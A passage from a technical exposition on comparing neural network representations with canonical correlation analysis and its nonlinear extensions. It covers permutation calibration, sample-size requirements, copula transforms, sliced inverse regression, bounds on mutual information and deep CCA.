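A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1. The share of pooled scores at least as large as s also gives a p-value.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks offer more pairs, so the best match improves with depth even if the layers are unrelated. To correct for this, we have to apply the same shuffle to all the layers of one network, find the best match again, and repeat this with new shuffles to get a distribution of best matches for setting the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not remove the inflation.

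Gröger and colleagues applied this method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. They compared 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, on 1,024 images with matching texts. The table shows how strongly a pair's similarity correlated with its language model's capability.

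| Similarity score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a distance-based kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Linear CKA with a formula for removing bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The distance-based kernel replaces each dot product with a similarity that decreases with the distance between two inputs. The neighbour scores count how many of an input's nearest neighbours in one model are also its nearest neighbours in the other. For independent models, the expected share of common neighbours is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs, so it does not depend on width.

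All 204 pairs were more similar than chance by every main measure, so the claim that vision and language models have something in common still holds. So does the claim that better language models are more similar to vision models in which inputs they place close together. The evidence that overall geometry also becomes more similar is much weaker. In a smaller comparison with one family of vision models, the upward trend in SVCCA scores also disappeared. For most pairs, similarity in the exact distances between close neighbours was indistinguishable from chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on the same neighbourhoods but not on the same global structure.

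They say that the global trend "largely disappears", which is a little strong for linear CKA, since a correlation of 0.45 remains. The formula for the bias-corrected version already removes the effect of width, so the correlation's fall from 0.65 to −0.01 suggests that much of that version's trend came from searching over more layers. Passing the shuffling test rules out only the possibility that two models have no relationship at all.

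### How many inputs are enough

The simplest protection against overfitting is to divide the inputs into two sets, compute the canonical directions on one, and measure the correlations on the other. If the two representations are independent, the correlations on the second set are zero on average. If they are related, the first correlation tends to be lower than ρ₁, because ρ₁ is the highest population correlation any pair of directions can have and the estimated pair usually falls slightly short of it. The measured value is still a fair measure of how strongly the estimated directions are correlated in the population.

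In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated Gaussian data with a single true mode. Correlations were too high on the data used for fitting and too low, by a similar amount, on held-out data. A gap between the two is therefore a useful sign that the sample is too small.

For a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature, counting the features of X and Y together, to detect the association 90% of the time and keep the errors in the correlation and the directions within 10%. Studies that relate brain scans to behaviour typically have about five samples per feature. Among 100 such analyses in 31 publications, the number of samples per feature alone predicted the reported correlations well (R² = 0.83), as we would expect if sampling error had produced much of their size.

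Real data followed the same pattern. With 100 principal components on each side, about 1,000 people from the Human Connectome Project were too few to give stable directions. With 20,000 people from the UK Biobank, the fitted and held-out correlations converged to about 0.5, and independent halves of the data gave nearly the same directions. This kind of agreement is convincing for CCA but less so for partial least squares, which in small samples gave fairly consistent but wrong directions because they were biased towards the first principal component.

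*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* repeated a 2017 study relating brain connectivity to symptoms, with about 1.3 people per variable. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, but neither was significant in a permutation test, and both fell to about zero on held-out data. Part of the inflation came from first using the same people to select, from about 30,000 connectivity measures, the 150 that correlated best with the symptoms. The original study's significance test did not include this kind of selection. If we use the target to choose neurons, a layer or a value of κ, we have to repeat that choice for every shuffle and make it without the held-out inputs.

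For two layers of 4,096 neurons each, 50 samples per feature would mean about 410,000 inputs. This is a large extrapolation from simulations with far fewer features, and the requirement depends heavily on the true correlation. Weaker modes need more inputs, so the weakest mode we want to keep determines the sample size. Helmer and colleagues also expect the requirement to rise when there are several modes.

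Collecting that many activation vectors from a language model is easy, since every word or part of a word produces one. But neighbouring words share most of their context, so a million vectors from a thousand documents contain much less information than a million independent samples. If we assign words to the fitting and held-out sets at random, parts of the same document will be in both, and the held-out correlations will be too high. We should instead assign whole documents to one set or the other. For shuffling, Gröger and colleagues similarly recommend permutations that preserve the dependence within groups, such as exchanging whole blocks of samples.

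## How non-Gaussian dependence defeats a linear truncation

Collecting more inputs reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help with dependence that covariances don't capture. Even with exact covariances, a canonical truncation of non-Gaussian data can rank a good direction too low or miss one that has all the information about the target. Some targets also depend on so many directions that no small linear summary preserves them.

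### A good direction with too low a score

Suppose a layer has one activation X, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is Y = X³. Each determines the other exactly. Their correlation is only

E[X⁴] / √(E[X²]·E[X⁶]) = 3/√15 ≈ 0.775,

because a straight line fits a cubic curve imperfectly. The Gaussian formula turns this into 0.66 bits, although the true mutual information is infinite.

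The error is harmless with a single activation, since there is only one direction to keep, but it matters when CCA must choose between directions. Suppose a layer has two independent normal activations, x₁ and x₂. The target coordinate Y₁ is the cube of a normal variable that has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, while Y₂ is normal and has a correlation of 0.75 with x₂. Cubing lowers the first correlation to 0.9 × 0.775 ≈ 0.70, so CCA ranks x₂ first. But x₁ carries 1.198 bits about the target and x₂ only 0.596, so truncating to one direction keeps the less informative one.

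Taking the cube root of Y₁ restores the correlation of 0.9 and the right order. If we know only that the function that distorted a variable was increasing, we can use normal scores instead. We rank the variable's n values, divide each rank by n + 1, and replace each value with the point that has this fraction of the standard normal distribution below it. With nine inputs, the largest value becomes 1.28 and the middle one becomes 0. Any increasing function of the variable has the same ranks and therefore the same normal scores.

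This repair is exact for data with a Gaussian copula. The copula of several continuous variables is the joint distribution of their quantiles, where a value's quantile is the share of its variable's distribution below it. The copula is Gaussian if the normal scores of all the variables are jointly Gaussian. It fully describes how the variables depend on one another, without the shapes of their individual distributions. *An information theoretic approach to statistical dependence* (2009) shows that mutual information depends only on the copula.

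Rey and Roth (2012), in *Meta-Gaussian Information Bottleneck*, use this to extend the Gaussian bottleneck solution to variables with distributions of any shape. Converting to normal scores does not change any of the mutual informations in the bottleneck problem, so the best summary of the scores is also the best summary of the original data. We compute the normal scores of every activation and every target coordinate, estimate their correlations, and apply the Gaussian method. The summary is linear in the scores, but generally not in the activations.

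The tests used simulated data with 15 activations and 15 target coordinates, with 1,000 samples for fitting the method and 10,000 new ones for measuring information. In one test, the data were Gaussian except that random outliers replaced 8% of the values in the fitting sample. In the others, the data had a Gaussian copula, but the individual variables followed heavy-tailed, exponential or U-shaped distributions. In every test, the method kept more information about the target than the ordinary Gaussian bottleneck did at the same level of compression. However, the simulated data were designed to satisfy the method's main assumption, and the measure of information relied on it too.

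The evidence from real data is more limited. On 2,195 records from a data set about communities and crime, every estimate of mutual information was too unstable to use, even with only ten predictors. Rey and Roth instead plotted a one-number summary for five ranges of the target. With their rank-based method, the summaries for different ranges overlapped less than with PCA or the ordinary Gaussian bottleneck. But Rey and Roth had selected the ten predictors by rank correlation with a target variable, which may have favoured their method.

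### What the Gaussian copula rules out

A Gaussian copula is a strong assumption. *MIND* (2021) compares it with the least structured copula that has the same rank correlation, and finds that the Gaussian one makes extreme values much more strongly dependent. For two normal variables, the joint densities under the two copulas differ by about 10% on average and by up to 50%.

Using normal scores also gives up CCA's property of finding the same projections after any invertible linear map of the layer. The normal-score method is unaffected by increasing transformations of individual neurons, but not by rotations that mix them. Data with a Gaussian copula generally no longer have one after rotation. The method therefore suits a layer only if its individual neurons are meaningful units.

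Many neurons also output exactly zero on a large share of inputs, so their ranks are tied and their copula is ambiguous. *Sparse Meta-Gaussian Information Bottleneck* (Rey, Roth and Fuchs, 2014) extended the approach to discrete variables and used it to select biomarkers for melanoma.

More importantly, a Gaussian copula excludes dependence that correlation misses. If an activation and a target coordinate have a Gaussian copula and are dependent, one tends to rise or fall as the other rises, so their ordinary correlation can't be zero. The assumption therefore allows curved relationships but excludes those in which one variable rises and then falls as the other increases.

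### A sufficient direction with no correlation

Suppose a layer has many independent standard normal activations and the target is Y = X₁². X₁ alone is a sufficient summary. But its covariance with the target is E[X₁³] = 0, because every positive value of X₁ has an equally likely negative counterpart with the same square. All the other activations are independent of Y, so every canonical correlation is zero and CCA ranks X₁ no higher than any other direction.

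A linear truncation can also keep the wrong direction. If the target is X₁² + 0.1·X₂, its correlation is 0.07 with X₂ and still zero with X₁. Truncating to one direction therefore keeps X₂ and drops X₁, even though X₁ accounts for 99.5% of the target's variance.

Transforming the target can't fix this. At any value of Y, the positive and negative values of X₁ balance, so X₁ is uncorrelated with every function of Y. We have to transform the layer or look at something other than its average at each value of Y. We need to do this only when choosing the direction, and the summary itself can remain linear. Predicting Y from the summary will require a nonlinear predictor, because a linear probe can't recover X₁² from X₁ any better than from the full layer.

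The one-bit product of two random signs, A and B, is a harder case. As in the earlier toy layer, A + B and A − B each determine the product without correlating with it. But A and B are each independent of the product, so even ranking the individual activations by their mutual information with it would discard both. To find A + B or A − B, we would have to rank all linear directions by mutual information.

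### Choosing linear directions by more than correlation

Sufficient dimension reduction is a family of statistical methods for finding linear directions like X₁. It assumes that the target depends on the layer only through a few projections,

Y = f(β₁ᵀX, …, β_KᵀX, ε),

where f is an unknown function and ε is noise independent of X. *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018) traces this model to a 1991 paper by Li. The aim is to find the central subspace, the smallest space of directions whose projections form a sufficient summary, without having to learn f.

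Li's method, **sliced inverse regression** (SIR), asks how the average activations change with the target:

1. Whiten the layer.
2. Sort the inputs by Y and cut them into slices of about equal size.
3. Average the whitened activations within each slice.
4. Find the principal components of these averages, weighting each slice by its size.

Slicing turns a continuous target into a class label, and SIR's directions are the ones CCA finds for that label. SIR therefore correlates linear functions of the layer with any function of the target that the slices can approximate. With fine slices, it gives X and X³ a squared correlation of 1, whereas CCA gives 0.6. In the earlier example with Y₁ and Y₂, slicing both coordinates finely would put x₁ ahead of x₂ without assuming that the distortion was increasing.

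SIR relies on a linearity condition, which requires the expected value of every other projection, given the relevant ones, to be a linear function of them. Jointly Gaussian activations satisfy it, as does any distribution with elliptical contours. Under this condition, changes in the average activations from slice to slice can only come from the relevant directions. A layer can easily violate the condition, although *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* notes that the literature regards it as mild because it restricts only the distribution of X (here, the activations). If one activation is normal, another is its square, and the target is the first activation plus noise, the slice averages of both activations change with the target, so SIR returns two directions where one is sufficient.

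SIR fails completely when Y = X₁². A slice with Y between 1 and 2 contains values of X₁ from −1.41 to −1 and from 1 to 1.41, which average to zero, and the same happens in every other slice. *A New Covariance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2019) notes that SIR can't recover any relevant direction when the target depends on the layer symmetrically in this way.

**Sliced average variance estimation** (SAVE), which Cook and Weisberg also introduced in 1991, uses the spread of the activations within each slice. After whitening, the covariance matrix of the whole layer is the identity I. For each slice h with covariance Σ_h, SAVE squares the matrix I − Σ_h. It then averages the squares over slices and keeps the eigenvectors of this average with the largest eigenvalues.

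*Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017) shows that averaging the differences I − Σ_h without squaring them gives the matrix that SIR uses, which explains why squaring helps. In the example, a thin slice at Y = y contains only the values √y and −√y of X₁, so its variance along X₁ is y and the difference is 1 − y. This difference is positive in some slices and negative in others, and it averages to zero because the mean of Y is 1. Its square averages to the variance of Y, which is 2. SAVE therefore gives X₁ an eigenvalue of 2 and every other direction an eigenvalue of 0.

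SAVE also requires that the spread of the remaining directions not depend on the relevant projections. Jointly Gaussian activations meet this condition, but not every distribution with elliptical contours does, although *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* states otherwise. If points are spread evenly over a disc, for example, x₂ varies more when x₁ is near the centre than when it is near the edge, so the variance of x₂ depends on x₁. For the target Y = x₁, SAVE gives the irrelevant x₂ an eigenvalue of 0.11, compared with 1 for x₁.

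The same paper cites Cook and Forzani's advice to try both methods. SIR estimates only an average in each slice, while SAVE estimates a whole covariance matrix. For a layer of 4,096 activations, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which must be estimated from only the inputs in that slice. Slicing also becomes impractical when the target has many coordinates. Dividing each of ten coordinates into just two ranges gives 1,024 cells, and if the target is another layer, it may have thousands of coordinates. These methods are therefore better suited to a label or a single property of the input than to comparisons between layers.

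We also have to decide how many directions to keep. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (2018) describes significance tests by Li and by Cook for whether the omitted eigenvalues differ from zero by more than sampling error.

### Targets that need every direction

Suppose the target is the squared length of the layer's activation vector, Y = X₁² + … + X_d², and the activations are independent standard normals. One nonlinear number, the squared length itself, keeps all the information about the target. But every linear direction contributes equally to the target's variance, so any k orthogonal directions account for only k/d of it.

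To avoid comparing infinite amounts of information, we can ask only whether the squared length is above its median, which is one bit. With 100 activations, any 50 perpendicular directions keep about 0.28 of that bit, and any 90 keep about two thirds.

SIR and SAVE can't find a small linear summary here because none exists, but SAVE shows what has gone wrong. The table compares what each method would find for several targets, given exact distributions and very fine slices. CCA's squared correlations and SIR's eigenvalues are on the same scale, but SAVE's eigenvalues are not.

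| Target | CCA, largest squared correlation | SIR, largest eigenvalue | SAVE eigenvalues | Linear directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁³ | 0.6 | 1 | 1 for X₁, 0 for the rest | 1 |
| X₁² | 0 | 0 | 2 for X₁, 0 for the rest | 1 |
| Product of the signs A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 for every direction | 1 |
| Squared length of X | 0 | 0 | 2/d for every direction | d |

Equal eigenvalues suggest that SAVE has found no small set of directions, but one may still exist. When the target is the product of two signs, A and B, either A + B or A − B is sufficient on its own, so there is no unique smallest subspace to find. This ambiguity arises because each activation takes only two values. If A and B are normal and the target is the sign of their product, the SAVE eigenvalues are still equal, but we need both directions.

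Many targets fall between X₁² and the squared length. If Y = X₁² + ½X₂² + ¼X₃² + …, with each weight half the previous one, X₁ alone accounts for 75% of Y's variance and the first two activations for 94%. A linear summary of a nonlinear target can therefore be very good if the target depends mostly on a few directions, provided we can find them.

### When the formula promises too much information

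The Gaussian formula gave too few bits in this section's examples so far, but it can also give too many, as it did earlier for a two-class label. Two fair coins that always land the same way have a correlation of 1, so the formula gives infinite information, but they share only one bit. *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) explains that if two variables determine each other exactly, their mutual information is infinite when they are continuous, but equals the entropy of either one when they are discrete.

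The overstatement is not limited to perfect correlation. For two fair coins with correlation r, the mutual information is

1 − H((1 + r)/2),

where H(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information* (2013) derives this as part of a more general lower bound for variables with two values. At r = 0.9, the coins share 0.714 bits and the Gaussian formula gives 1.198. At r = 0.5, the values are 0.189 and 0.208, and at r = 0.2 both are about 0.029. The formula is therefore least reliable for the strongest modes, where it also assigns the most information.

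Foster and Grassberger (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, corrected an earlier claim that a covariance matrix alone implies a lower bound on mutual information. Non-Gaussian variables have a lower joint entropy than Gaussian variables with the same covariance, which raises mutual information, but their individual entropies can also be lower, which reduces it. The second effect can be larger than the first, so a lower bound has to take the individual distributions into account.

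We have seen that the formula is a lower bound if X and Y are each Gaussian, but only one of them needs to be. Suppose X is normal with variance 1, so its entropy is ½ log₂(2πe) bits. The best linear prediction of X from Y has an error with variance 1 − ρ², and no variable with this variance has more entropy than a normal one, which has ½ log₂(2πe(1 − ρ²)) bits. Knowing Y therefore removes at least −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of uncertainty about X. The same argument works for vectors if one of them is jointly Gaussian. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) also derives bounds under restrictions on the distribution of only one of the two variables.

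For example, a normally distributed projection can have a correlation of at most 0.798 with a label that splits the inputs evenly in two, which it reaches when the label is the sign of the projection. The formula then gives 0.73 bits, below the true value of one bit. If the projection has two separate clusters, its correlation with the label can approach 1, and the formula's value then grows without bound.

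This matters for the most common use of CCA on networks, where the target is a class label. A class label isn't Gaussian, so the formula is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the layer is Gaussian. For a layer with clusters or many exact zeros, the formula may be too high or too low. Foster and Grassberger suggest replacing each variable by its ranks, which gives a valid bound based on rank correlation. This works for a pair of single numbers, but ranking the coordinates of a vector one at a time does not determine their joint distribution.

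### Making the data as Gaussian as possible

Normal scores transform each variable without considering the other. Painsky and Tishby ask how much better we could do with transformations chosen to work together. They look for functions U = φ(X) and V = ψ(Y) that are each normally distributed and have the largest possible correlation ρ. For single numbers,

I(X;Y) ≥ I(U;V) ≥ −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

The first step loses information if the transformations merge values that matter, and the second loses any nonlinear dependence between U and V. Both steps become equalities only if the transformations preserve everything and make the pair jointly Gaussian, in which case linear methods would be enough for the transformed data.

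Their algorithm improves one transformation at a time:

1. Start with a random function of Y and convert it to normal scores to get V.
2. For each value of X, compute the average value of V, and convert these averages to normal scores to get U.
3. For each value of Y, compute the average value of U, and convert these averages to normal scores to get V.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the correlation stops rising.

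Converting the averages to normal scores is the best choice at each step, because two sets of numbers correlate most strongly when they are in the same order. If the variable is a class label, its few values can't form a normal distribution, so the method spreads each class randomly over its own share of the normal curve. The search can end at a local optimum, so Painsky and Tishby start it from several random functions.

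Dropping the requirement that U and V be normal gives an upper limit on their correlation. This limit is the maximal correlation of X and Y, ρ_max, which the alternating conditional expectations (ACE) algorithm finds by repeating the same steps without the normal scores. If U and V are jointly Gaussian, they therefore share at most −½ log₂(1 − ρ_max²) bits. If X and Y share more than this, no pair of single-number transformations can preserve all the information and also be jointly Gaussian.

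The lemma as printed omits the factor ½, so its threshold, −log(1 − ρ_max²), is twice the correct value. The lemma is still true, but it does not cover distributions whose information falls between the two values. The omission must be a slip, because the numerical example that follows uses the correct formula. Painsky and Tishby repeat the omission in the final journal version.

The paper makes a more serious error in claiming that the lemma also holds when U and V are vectors with any number of coordinates. Suppose three independent Gaussian pairs each have a correlation of 0.9, and we interleave the digits of the three numbers on each side to make single numbers X and Y. The maximal correlation of X and Y is still 0.9, so even the threshold as printed is only 2.40 bits. X and Y share 3.59 bits, yet separating the digits again gives two jointly Gaussian vectors with no loss. With vectors,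 we have to count the information in every mode, not just the strongest.

### How much the transformations preserve

In the main example in Painsky and Tishby, X is standard normal and Y is a mixture. On half of the inputs, Y equals X plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. On the other half, Y is independent of X and is normal with mean 10 and variance 1. The two halves hardly overlap, so the value of Y is enough to tell which half it came from. The mutual information is 1.66 bits, but the raw correlation is only 0.098, because the difference in mean between the halves accounts for most of the variance of Y.

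| Transformation | Correlation | Bits by the Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.098 | 0.007 |
| Normal scores | 0.288 | 0.063 |
| Shift the unrelated half of Y from 10 to 0, then rescale the related half | 0.497 | 0.204 |
| ACE, then normal scores | 0.646 | 0.389 |
| Alternating search with normal scores at each step | 0.66 | 0.411 |
| Upper limit from ACE alone | 0.703 | 0.492 |

The alternating search gives more than six times as many bits as plain normal scores, but only a quarter of the true information. The upper limit is 30%, so any pair of single-number transformations that made this example suitable for Gaussian methods would lose most of the information.

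In the shifted version, the two halves of Y overlap, and the true mutual information falls from 1.66 to 0.95 bits. The formula captures only 0.204 bits of this. Most of the rest comes from Y following X closely on some inputs and not at all on others, which a single correlation averages into a moderate relationship.

ACE's best function of Y is zero on the unrelated half of the inputs and proportional to Y on the related half, so the unrelated inputs add no noise. Because the function is exactly zero on half of the inputs, its distribution is far from normal, and imposing normality therefore lowers the correlation from 0.703 to 0.66.

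Painsky and Tishby also tested vectors with up to eight coordinates. In one test, X was Gaussian and Y was X plus Gaussian noise of the same variance, but they then reversed the sign of every value between −1 and 1 in both vectors. This transformation is invertible, so it loses no information, and it leaves each coordinate exactly normal. Normal scores therefore do not help, and the resulting bound was very poor. ACE undid the sign reversal and recovered all the information.

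When the variables were exponential instead of Gaussian, even ACE fell short of the true information, so some loss was unavoidable by the paper's criterion. With five coordinates, converting ACE's output to Gaussian vectors still kept more than half of the information. The conversion repeatedly rotated each vector and replaced its coordinates with normal scores, using a random search to find rotations that preserved the correlations. The share of information kept was much smaller in the vector version of the mixture example.

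They then transformed single-number versions of the exponential and mixture examples and applied the Gaussian information bottleneck to them. When the summary kept few bits about X, it held nearly as much information about Y as the best summary they could find by numerical search. The gap widened as they allowed more bits. This suggests that non-Gaussian dependence harms a very coarse summary less than a detailed one, although the evidence comes from two artificial distributions and the numerical search isn't guaranteed to find the optimum.

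These transformations are hard to estimate for a whole layer. ACE needs the average of one variable at each value of the other, which Painsky and Tishby estimated from nearby samples. Nearby samples are scarce in high dimensions, so they had to switch to a cruder method above five coordinates, with visibly worse results. Karakasis and Saad warn of another problem, that a high correlation between two transformed views may come from the transformations themselves, especially if we choose them from a rich class.

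## Nonlinear canonical analysis and what it costs

Linear CCA pairs a weighted sum of activations with a weighted sum of target coordinates. Nonlinear CCA pairs a function f(X) with a function g(Y), where f and g can have any shape. The largest correlation such a pair can reach is called the maximal correlation. It is zero only if X and Y are independent, so nonlinear CCA always finds some correlation when Y depends on X, whereas linear CCA finds none when Y = X₁². But a summary usually needs several functions, and ranking them by correlation can fill it with copies of the same information.

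### The full sequence of nonlinear modes

Any function g of the target gives rise to a function of the layer, the average of g(Y) for given activations, E[g(Y) | X]. The operator that turns one into the other is linear even when g is not, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Under mild conditions it therefore has a singular value decomposition, just as the whitened cross-covariance M does. Its singular functions fᵢ and gᵢ have mean 0 and variance 1 and satisfy

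E[gᵢ(Y) | X] = σᵢ fᵢ(X)  and  E[fᵢ(X) | Y] = σᵢ gᵢ(Y).

The singular value σᵢ is the correlation between fᵢ(X) and gᵢ(Y), and σ₁ is the maximal correlation. As in linear CCA, each function correlates with its partner and with none of the others.

Huang, Makur and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference*, derive these modes for variables with finitely many values and trace the idea back to Hirschfeld. The joint distribution is then exactly

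P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y)·[1 + Σᵢ σᵢ fᵢ(x) gᵢ(y)].

If every σᵢ is zero, the expansion reduces to the formula for independent variables. It also shows that the functions fᵢ with σᵢ above zero form a sufficient summary of X, since the probability of any y depends on x only through them. The corresponding result for linear CCA required Gaussian data. If one variable has K possible values and the other has at least as many, there are at most K − 1 modes. For example, one variable could be a layer containing two independent random signs, A and B, and the other their product. The layer has four possible states and the product has two, so there is a single mode. Its function of the layer is AB, with a correlation of 1, whereas every linear correlation between the layer and the product is zero.

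When X and Y take finitely many values, we can compute the modes by running ordinary CCA on their one-hot encodings. This doesn't work for a real layer, because almost every input gives a different activation vector. We therefore have to restrict the functions, and the available methods differ mainly in how they do this.

### Alternating conditional expectations

Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman's ACE algorithm (1985) finds the first mode by applying the two averages in turn. It follows the same steps as Painsky and Tishby's alternating search, except that it rescales each set of averages to variance 1 instead of converting it to normal scores.

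For a fixed g, no function of X correlates better with g(Y) than the conditional average of g(Y) given X, so no step can lower the correlation. Before rescaling, each full cycle multiplies the component of g along mode i by σᵢ², so the first mode comes to dominate. Suppose the first two modes have correlations 0.9 and 0.81, and the starting function has 36% of its variance in the first mode and 64% in the second. After ten cycles, the second mode's share is 2.6%. Convergence is slower if the two correlations are closer. To find later modes, we remove at every step the components along the functions already found.

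Breiman and Friedman designed ACE for regression with several predictors. Their version fits a sum, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + …, with a separate function for each predictor. We can plot each function to see what it does. But no such sum correlates with the product of A and B, so finding that product requires functions that take the whole layer as input.

With real data, ACE has to average over nearby inputs. If every activation vector occurs only once, averaging over exact matches makes f copy g, so the correlation is 1 whatever the data are. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to average out noise without smoothing away real structure.

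### Kernel CCA and deep CCA

Kernel CCA builds its functions from a measure of similarity between inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2w²), which is close to 1 for nearby activation vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Each function is a weighted sum of similarities to the n inputs in the sample,

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + α_n k(x, x_n),

and g has the same form on the target's side. The method then looks for the weights that maximise the correlation between f(X) and g(Y).

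With n weights and n distinct inputs, f can take any values on the sample, so it can match any g exactly and the maximum correlation is always 1. Kornblith and colleagues identified the same problem in layers with at least as many neurons as inputs. To prevent this, kernel CCA adds a penalty, κ‖f‖², to the variance of f in the denominator of the correlation, and does the same for g. The norm ‖f‖ is large when f changes sharply between similar inputs, so the penalty favours smooth functions. Fukumizu, Bach and Gretton proved in 2007 that the estimated functions converge to the true ones if the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the sample grows.

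Each kernel matrix has n² entries, so for 100,000 inputs it takes about 80 gigabytes at double precision, although approximations can reduce this. We also have to keep the sample to evaluate f on a new input.

Deep CCA, which Andrew, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2013, replaces the kernels with two neural networks. One reads X and the other reads Y, and each produces k outputs. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the sum of the k canonical correlations between their outputs. In the version that Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*, analyse, this is the sum of the singular values of

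(Σ_Z + εI)^(−1/2) Σ_ZZ′ (Σ_Z′ + εI)^(−1/2),

where Z and Z′ are the outputs of the two networks. The whitening is essential. Without it, doubling the outputs of both networks would quadruple their covariance, so the objective would have no maximum. It also stops the outputs from all being copies of the first mode, though only in the weak sense that they must be uncorrelated.

The ridge constant ε keeps the matrix inverses stable but does not prevent overfitting. If both networks multiply their outputs by 100, ε becomes negligible and the functions are as complicated as before. Only the size of the networks, the way we train them and the number of inputs can limit overfitting. Each training batch also needs to be large relative to the number of outputs. In a batch of 1,024 inputs, chance alone gives a mean squared correlation of about 0.01 if each network has ten outputs, and about 0.49 if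 each has 500.

### When the square of one mode displaces another

Replacing linear functions with more flexible ones never lowers the maximum correlation between one function of X and one function of Y, but it can reduce the information in a summary with a fixed number of outputs.

Take a single Gaussian mode, with t = ρs + √(1 − ρ²)·e, where e is normal with variance 1 and independent of s. Averaging t² − 1 for a given s leaves

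E[t² − 1 | s] = ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(s² − 1).

The conditional-expectation operator maps t² − 1 to ρ²(s² − 1), so these two functions form a nonlinear mode with correlation ρ². The next mode pairs s³ − 3s with t³ − 3t and has correlation ρ³. In general, the Hermite polynomial of degree n gives a mode with correlation ρⁿ. With several canonical modes, products of these polynomials are also modes, and their correlations multiply. For example, s₁s₂ and t₁t₂ have correlation ρ₁ρ₂.

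All these products are at most ρ₁, which is why no nonlinear function of Gaussian data can beat the first canonical direction. But they can beat the second. Suppose a layer and a target are jointly Gaussian with canonical correlations 0.9 and 0.7. Nonlinear CCA ranks the functions of the layer like this:

| Outputs | Function it adds | Correlation | Bits kept by nonlinear CCA | Bits kept by linear CCA |
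|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ | 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | s₁² − 1 | 0.81 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | s₁³ − 3s₁ | 0.729 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 4 | s₂ | 0.7 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

With two outputs, nonlinear CCA keeps the first mode, s₁, and its square. The second output adds no information because s₁ determines s₁², so the summary loses the 0.49 bits in the second mode. This pair still scores higher on the nonlinear CCA objective than the first two modes would, since 0.9 + 0.81 is more than 0.9 + 0.7. The whitening constraint allows the pair because s₁ and s₁² are uncorrelated.

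Uncorrelated linear projections of Gaussian data are independent, so the correlations from linear CCA determine the total information. Nonlinear functions of the same data can be uncorrelated yet completely redundant, so their canonical correlations σᵢ don't determine the total, except when the dependence is weak. The mutual information is then about 0.72 Σσᵢ² bits. For a single Gaussian mode with correlation 0.2, this formula gives 0.030 bits, close to the true value of 0.029. For a correlation of 0.9, it gives 3.08 bits instead of 1.20, because the sum includes a term for every power of the mode, although the higher powers add no new information.

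### Rectifying the output of linear CCA

An intermediate design alternates linear CCA with a fixed nonlinearity. Rectified spectral units, proposed in 2026, use the recent past of a signal as X and its future as Y. Each unit projects the past onto a canonical direction and keeps only the positive or only the negative part of the result. A second layer of units does the same with the outputs of the first. Without the rectification, the second layer would add nothing, because a linear function of linear functions is still linear.

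In a two-layer network trained on moving natural scenes, the first-layer units developed filters similar to those of neurons in the fly's early visual system, and the second-layer units became selective for the direction of motion. This shows that a simple nonlinearity between two rounds of CCA can produce useful features without training the whole network at once. However, the similarity to fly neurons does not measure how much information the features keep.

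The design can also produce the same redundancy. The positive and negative parts of s₁ add up to |s₁|, and their difference is s₁. If ρ₁ is 0.9, the absolute values of s₁ and its partner have a correlation of 0.777. A second round of CCA with two outputs would therefore keep s₁ and |s₁| rather than a second mode with correlation 0.7. If the first round finds no correlation, as with Y = X₁², it has no basis for choosing the direction to rectify.

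### A condition that rules out the redundant modes

Han and colleagues ask when nonlinear CCA can recover hidden variables. Two sets of Gaussian variables, s and s′, have canonical correlations between 0 and 1, but we observe only x = g(s) and x′ = g′(s′). The functions g and g′ are unknown and may be highly nonlinear, though neither gives the same output for two different inputs. Han and colleagues prove that nonlinear CCA recovers s and s′ up to an invertible affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) if the number of outputs equals the number of hidden variables and

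ρ_min > ρ_max².

Any invertible change to X leaves the nonlinear modes unchanged, so we can analyse the problem as if we observed s and s′ directly. The modes are then products of Hermite polynomials. Every mode of degree two or more has a correlation of at most ρ_max², so all the linear modes come first if their correlations exceed ρ_max². If the largest correlation is 0.9, the other linear correlations must be above 0.81; if it is 0.5, they need only be above 0.25. In the paper's counterexample, with linear correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the second linear mode comes seventh, after the polynomials of degree one to six in the first variable.

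The same proof gives a weaker condition for a truncation. Recovering the first k modes with k outputs only requires ρ_k to exceed both ρ₁² and ρ_{k+1}.

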